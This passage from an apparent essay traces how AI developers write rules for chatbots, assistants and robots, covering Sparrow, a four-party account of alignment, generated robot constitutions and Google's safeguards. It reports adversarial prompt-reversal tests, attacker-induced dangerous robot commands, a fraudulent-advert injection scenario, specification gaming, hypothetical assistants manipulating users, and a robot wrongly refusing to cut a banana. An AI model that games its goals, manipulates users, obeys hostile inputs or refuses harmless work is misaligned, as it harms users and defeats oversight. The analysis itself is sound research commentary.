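Raters agreed more often about the specific rules than about general harm, scoring 0.53 against 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Classifiers also did better on the specific rules, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85 against 0.77. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless dialogue, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The two findings are probably connected, since a classifier can't learn a consistent standard from raters who don't share one. Even 0.53 is only moderate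 agreement, so raters still disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule when they had the rule's text in front of them.

Narrow questions seem to help models grade replies, too. Mu and colleagues observed that language models were more accurate at answering specific questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than at rating a reply against a long policy. They used a language model as their grader and needed only 518 hand-labelled replies to tune its instructions.

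But a list of rules covers only what its writers thought of. In at least 19 of the 566 dialogues (about 3%) where participants looked for harm of any kind, they found something that none of the specific rules covered. This is a minimum because participants could find only the harms they thought to look for. Zuccarelli similarly objected that a fixed rule may hold in most cases but miss rare and sensitive ones. The experiment gives developers a reason to use both kinds of rule, because specific rules produce better judgements and open-ended probing finds harms missing from the list.

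### Harms visible only in aggregate

Sparrow also became more biased on some tests as it learned to follow its rules, even though one of them prohibited stereotypes. Winogender tests whether a model connects pronouns with occupations in stereotyped ways, for instance by assuming that "she" must be the nurse. Sparrow's bias score on it was 0.10, up from 0.06 for the baseline. BBQ includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, such as which of two people is bad with technology, and measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype. On these ambiguous questions, the bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Both increases are modest, and the tests are artificial.

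The rule could not have prevented this, because raters and classifiers apply it to one conversation at a time. If a thousand users ask for a story about a doctor, and the doctor is a man in every story, no single story breaks the rule. The bias exists only across the full set of stories, which nobody in the rating process sees.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria with adjustable weights. They argue that a grader cannot reliably recognise discrimination from one reply, because a harsh assessment of a job applicant may reflect a weak application. Nor can it reliably recognise sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because the model may sincerely agree. For these criteria, the grader compares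 the reply with new replies to an altered prompt, which might omit the applicant's sex or the user's opinion, and gives the original reply a low score if the substance changes.

This would catch a chatbot that judges women's applications more harshly, but not the stories about doctors, because that prompt contains no detail to remove. Someone would have to count across many replies. The same researchers did find that explicit criteria limit the damage from biased raters. Ordinary reward models trained on preference labels with a built-in gender bias largely reproduced it, while the reward built from written criteria passed on much less.

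### Who chose the rules

DeepMind's researchers chose Sparrow's rules, with advice from experts. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge this and leave wider participation to later work. DeepMind called the rules "preliminary" and said that a better set would need input from policymakers, social scientists, ethicists, users and affected groups. Irving told VentureBeat, "It can't just be DeepMind researchers deciding what the rules are, obviously."

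According to the paper, Gabriel helped with its sociotechnical side, including curating the rules, so he took part in choosing them without the fair procedure he had called for two years earlier. This is defensible for a research prototype with provisional rules, but it puts the engineering before the choice of values, an order Gabriel had criticised as the simple thesis. The bias results and the scoring formula suggest that the method would not work for every set of rules, although DeepMind expected it to work equally well with a more rigorous set. A system that scores single replies has trouble with a rule about fair treatment across thousands of users, and one that averages its rules cannot treat any of them as an absolute prohibition. Both limits support Gabriel's doubt about the simple thesis.

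A rule can suit Sparrow's method and still be harmful, and Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the method to enforce such rules. A government could add the rule "Do not criticise public officials", pay people to probe for violations and train the classifier in the same way. Gaebler and colleagues showed that changing a model's politics can take little effort when its reward has separate parts. They raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, and the answers of three language models moved to the right, even on topics that they had left out of the training. They state that their framework does not determine which priorities a model should have. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy.

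DeepMind did not deploy Sparrow in 2022 because, as Irving put it, the system had "a lot of biases and flaws". OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. In January 2023, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told TIME that the company was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow that year and was taking its time to work on features such as citing sources. DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public. Google put its effort into other chatbots, and by the end of the year its technical report *Gemini* (2023) described a different way of using written standards. Google collected data from people and also had a language model revise responses and choose between them according to variants of the company's content policy, a recipe "loosely inspired" by constitutional AI.

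## From 2024 to 2026: the AI assistants report, robot constitutions and Gemini

Sparrow could search the web, but it mainly answered questions. By late 2023, Google and its competitors were also building assistants meant to act for people, for instance by making bookings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) is a book-length study of such systems. Most of its 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. Gabriel and Google Research's Geoff Keeling wrote the chapter on value alignment.

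### Four parties instead of two

The 2018 agenda considered one agent and one user. The chapter adds the developer and society, which makes alignment a relationship between four parties. Developers have their own goals, such as revenue for a company or national priorities for a state, and society includes people who never use the assistant.

On this four-party account, an assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits her when she asks it to and in the way she expects. Requiring her to ask protects her from an assistant that reorganises her life for her own good. But Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", because a user can ask for things that harm other people.

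Suppose a nurse who has just moved to a new city asks her assistant to find her a flat near the hospital. The chapter lists eight kinds of misalignment, and her request could go wrong in all eight ways:

| Who gains | Who loses | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | User | Talks her into a damp flat because that completes its task |
| AI system | Society | Persuades her to overstate her income so that its application succeeds |
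| User | Society | Books every viewing slot in the area in her name |
| Developer | User | Puts flats from an agency that pays the developer commission at the top |
| Developer | Society | Collects data on what tenants can afford, which the developer sells to landlords to help them raise rents |
| Society | User | Reports all her searches to the police in the name of national security |
| Nobody | User | Crashes and loses her documents |
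| Nobody | Society | Skips adverts in minority languages, so those flats stand empty |

The list deliberately leaves out two other possibilities. If the nurse turns on strong privacy settings, the developer loses valuable data, which may be bad for business but isn't a moral fault in the assistant. She may also ignore the goal that the assistant is steering her towards. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* assumes that such assistants have no moral standing, so this wrongs nobody.

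An assistant is misaligned only if it favours one party *disproportionately*. The nurse will probably get a flat that somebody else wanted, and that alone is no reason for complaint. Booking every viewing would be unfair, while booking one is fine, but the list doesn't settle whether five is too many. Gabriel and colleagues think that intuition is often enough to spot a disproportionate result, but that the standard itself has to come from wider principles about justice and rights. The four-party account can therefore be used to identify who might have a complaint, but not to determine whether the complaint is justified. It still improves on the 2018 agenda, which didn't account for a developer whose interests conflict with the user's.

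### The limits of "helpful, honest and harmless"

Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021 that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and colleagues call this a useful starting point that has worked well for chatbots, but they doubt that it will be enough for assistants that take actions.

Its examples of harm come mostly from question answering and leave out effects that build up over months of use, harms from assistants interacting with each other, and the disadvantage to people who have no assistant. The framework also assumes that a user's interests can be combined into one overall balance, without defining "interest". The nurse wants a short commute, quiet nights and some savings, and no flat offers all three. Someone has to decide which matters most, and the authors expect guidance to come from the user and from principles society chooses for that kind of use.

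Conflicts between people are even harder. If a letting agent asks the assistant why the nurse left her last flat, and the reason is that her flatmate had a breakdown, an honest answer would help the agent but expose the flatmate. Weighing the benefit against the harm may be the wrong method, because the flatmate arguably has a right to privacy. Gabriel and colleagues also object that the framework values honesty only as a means to other benefits, when truth and justice may matter in their own right.

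They share Gabriel's earlier doubts about user preferences, and add that satisfying every user may harm society. They point to the spread of misinformation on platforms built for engagement. Paid raters' preferences are no substitute for users', since the raters may be very different from the people who use the model.

The paper also criticizes written principles, on the grounds that developers often choose them privately and from a mixture of sources. It cites Sparrow as an example.

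Their answer, as in Gabriel's 2020 paper, is fair social deliberation that produces principles people actively endorse. The principles may vary with the activity, local customs and context. A city that allocates flats by waiting list might reasonably want to limit the nurse's assistant differently from a city with an open housing market. The suggested methods include public deliberation, asking affected communities, reinterpreting existing social practices, and hypothetical choices behind the veil of ignorance, like those Weidinger and colleagues studied. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to keep asking developers, "Who gave you the right to decide?"

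### Fair claims and fiduciary duties

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of fair processes. The 2024 chapter had presented legitimacy as the last of several problems with "helpful, honest and harmless". The 2025 article treats it as a reason to replace both that formula and alignment to human intentions, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects.

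Gabriel and Keeling argue that these processes can generate a complete set of principles that is sensitive to context. Completeness is the hardest part to accept, because a fair procedure does not resolve LaCroix's objection that widely shared values are vague. Separate deliberations about renting, medicine and schooling would give more definite answers, but a great many would be needed. Gabriel and several DeepMind colleagues have since joined outside researchers in writing Levine, Franklin and colleagues' *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. The paper defends a contractualist approach, which judges conduct by whether the people affected could agree to it.

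In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich and a co-author of the 2024 report, examines the case in which an assistant serves its developer at the user's expense. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's important interests and has undertaken to act for that person. Lange argues that many developers are fiduciaries because they control how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, users cannot check these choices, and users come to depend on the assistant over months. In his view, developers undertake to act for the user by designing an assistant that presents itself as being on her side and invites her to rely on it.

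A developer in this position owes its users four duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. It can breach them without harming anyone. Suppose the agency that pays commission has the best flat for the nurse. She loses nothing, so it is hard to find a victim under the four-party account. On Lange's view, the developer still has a conflict of loyalty if the commission influenced the ranking, and it must eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop. The same reasoning applies to RLHF when a company lets measures of engagement or satisfaction shape an assistant's training.

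The weak point is the undertaking, because developers can write terms of service that deny any such promise. Some legal scholars also regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which would presumably let companies exclude them by contract. Lange replies that the law often holds people to undertakings that their contracts disclaim. Scholars also still dispute whether online services should count as fiduciaries.

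Lange offers the account as a complement to Gabriel and Keeling's. It is attractive because the duties follow from the relationship, so users don't have to wait for society to deliberate. But an agent loyal to the nurse has no obvious reason to leave any viewing slots for other tenants. Lange sets aside such conflicts between users, which still require principles for society as a whole.

### Robot constitutions

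DeepMind's robotics researchers needed usable rules sooner, because robots can injure people. In AutoRT, a DeepMind system from 2024, a language model controlled robots and checked its own plans against a "robot constitution", a set of hand-written rules about safety and the robots' physical limits. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) thought a hand-written list would miss too many rare dangers, so in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* they tried generating the rules from data.

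Roboticists in 2009 dismissed the idea of building in Asimov's laws because the laws were in English, asking "how the heck do you program that?" With a language model, a developer can write the rules in English at the start of the prompt.

The process starts with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator edits the picture. Gemini then invents situations and instructions for the new picture, some desirable and some not, and writes rules against the undesirable ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

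This produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. A merging step adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. In an amending step, a language model generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and rewrites the rule to handle it. For instance, Asimov's first law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. The researchers can repeat the amending step many times.

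To test the constitutions, Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark from the edited pictures, injury reports from American hospitals, and moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The model must classify each instruction as breaking the constitution or not. Its score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. Random guessing scores about 50%.

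The team tested each constitution in two modes. In the adversarial mode, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution if it has one. This gives a rough measure of how much guidance the text itself contains. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
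| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| The same nine, amended ten times by Gemini | 8,021 | 87.9% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
| 32 rules generated from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

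The paper's main result is the 84.3% in the last row, almost 26 points above the model with no constitution. Most of that gap comes from the adversarial mode, where a model without a constitution has only the instruction to reverse its values to follow. In normal mode the gain is about four points. This comparison also slightly favours the constitutions, because the researchers asked the model without one a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable.

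Generating rules from data was not enough by itself. The 32 unamended rules scored below Asimov's three laws in both modes, and in normal mode they did worse than having no constitution. Anthropic's hand-written principles, once Gemini had amended them, matched the best generated constitution in normal mode. People labelled only 1,140 of the benchmark's test cases, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. Amending didn't always help, and ten rounds of it cut the average score of the three laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

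Detailed rules were most useful in the adversarial mode. A short constitution based on the idea of a good person, amended once, had a normal score of 88.8%, the highest the researchers list, but scored only 61.3% when the prompt reversed the model's idea of good. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" leaves much less to interpret. Sparrow's raters had also agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general.

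Sermanet and colleagues propose using a constitution to veto commands, which Sparrow's formula did not allow. A separate "safety brain" would check every command before it reaches the robot's body. They haven't built the whole system, but they tested the check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already got a model to issue a dangerous command. The checking model caught 71.4% of the commands without a constitution and all of them with some constitutions. It also caught all of them without a constitution when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step and stressed that the scene was real, so a second check may matter as much as the rules.

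The researchers call their method bottom-up, and it does derive rules from cases, but it produces a written text, which people associate with top-down design. The labels "bottom-up" and "top-down" each combine two separate choices, where a standard comes from and how developers express it. The cases also depend partly on Gemini, which generates the dangers in settings taken from real pictures and accidents, and then writes the rules. The constitution largely puts Gemini's existing judgement into words, which may be why it improves that judgement so little in normal mode.

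Sermanet and colleagues give two reasons for still using a constitution. The small, fast models that robots often need may lack this common sense, and people can read a text, edit it and cite the rule behind a decision. Sermanet and colleagues also want people to review every constitution carefully before using it. That would be hard with the highest-scoring one, which at nearly 300,000 characters is about as long as a short novel. The 32 rules inspired by science fiction score only two points lower and are far easier to check.

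In a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because it was fragile, and refused an egg because the constitution told it to avoid harming living things. The researchers count the banana refusal as a mistake, but not the egg refusal, because people disagree about using animals for food. A benchmark score can't settle that disagreement, because the labels record what a group of people preferred. A score of 84.3% measures agreement with that group, and even a perfect score wouldn't give a vegan household a reason to accept the group's view. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend a universal constitution, because they think rules must fit different laws and cultures.

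*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains what would make such rules legitimate by comparing them with the decisions of public health officials. Nobody elects these officials, but people generally have reason to accept their decisions because democratic institutions oversee them and because they can give reasons that others can challenge. A hospital could meet both conditions for its robots' rules whether a person or Gemini had drafted them, and it could fail both even with a constitution that scores very well.

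### How Google shapes Gemini

Google describes its own practice in its annual report on responsible AI, the *Progress Report* (2026). The company starts with written policies on what its products may produce, covering areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. It trains its models to follow these policies, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and reinforcement learning. It then adds safeguards outside the model, including filters for harmful content and system instructions that apply under certain conditions.

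This is a hybrid approach with more layers than Sparrow had. If a user asks about doubling her father's dose of blood-pressure tablets, the medical policy can influence the answer through training, an instruction added to the prompt, or a filter. A filter can block a reply even if a reward model would score it highly.

For the version of Gemini that acts inside the Chrome browser, Google added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which vetoes actions that do not match the user's intent. The user must also confirm payments and social media posts. These measures could stop a fraudulent advert from tricking the nurse's assistant into sending a deposit. But the critic would not stop the assistant from booking every viewing if she wanted it to. On the four-party account, other safeguards would have to protect the other tenants.

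Google sets the content policies itself, with advice from internal and external experts. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. A council of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term effects of more general AI. Google also collects feedback from users and gives outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, early access to models. Users and testers can report that a model behaves badly, but this doesn't give them a say in what counts as bad behaviour. Google mentions experts but no public procedure when it describes how it develops the policies. The fair deliberation that Gabriel and his co-authors call for is their own position and isn't part of Google's account of its practice.

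The robot constitutions are more clearly linked to products, since Google cites them as an example of the safety research its Gemini robotics work builds on.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) deals mainly with misuse and loss of control. Its alignment assessment covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal wording of a goal but not its intent. Tests like these can measure whether a model follows a standard, but not whether the right people chose that standard.

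Google publicly describes how Gemini should behave across its AI Principles, policies and reports on individual models. Anthropic has a single text, *Claude’s Constitution*, which it treats as the final authority on its vision for Claude. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic stresses that it explains the reasons for what it asks of Claude. OpenAI also publishes a general description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec.
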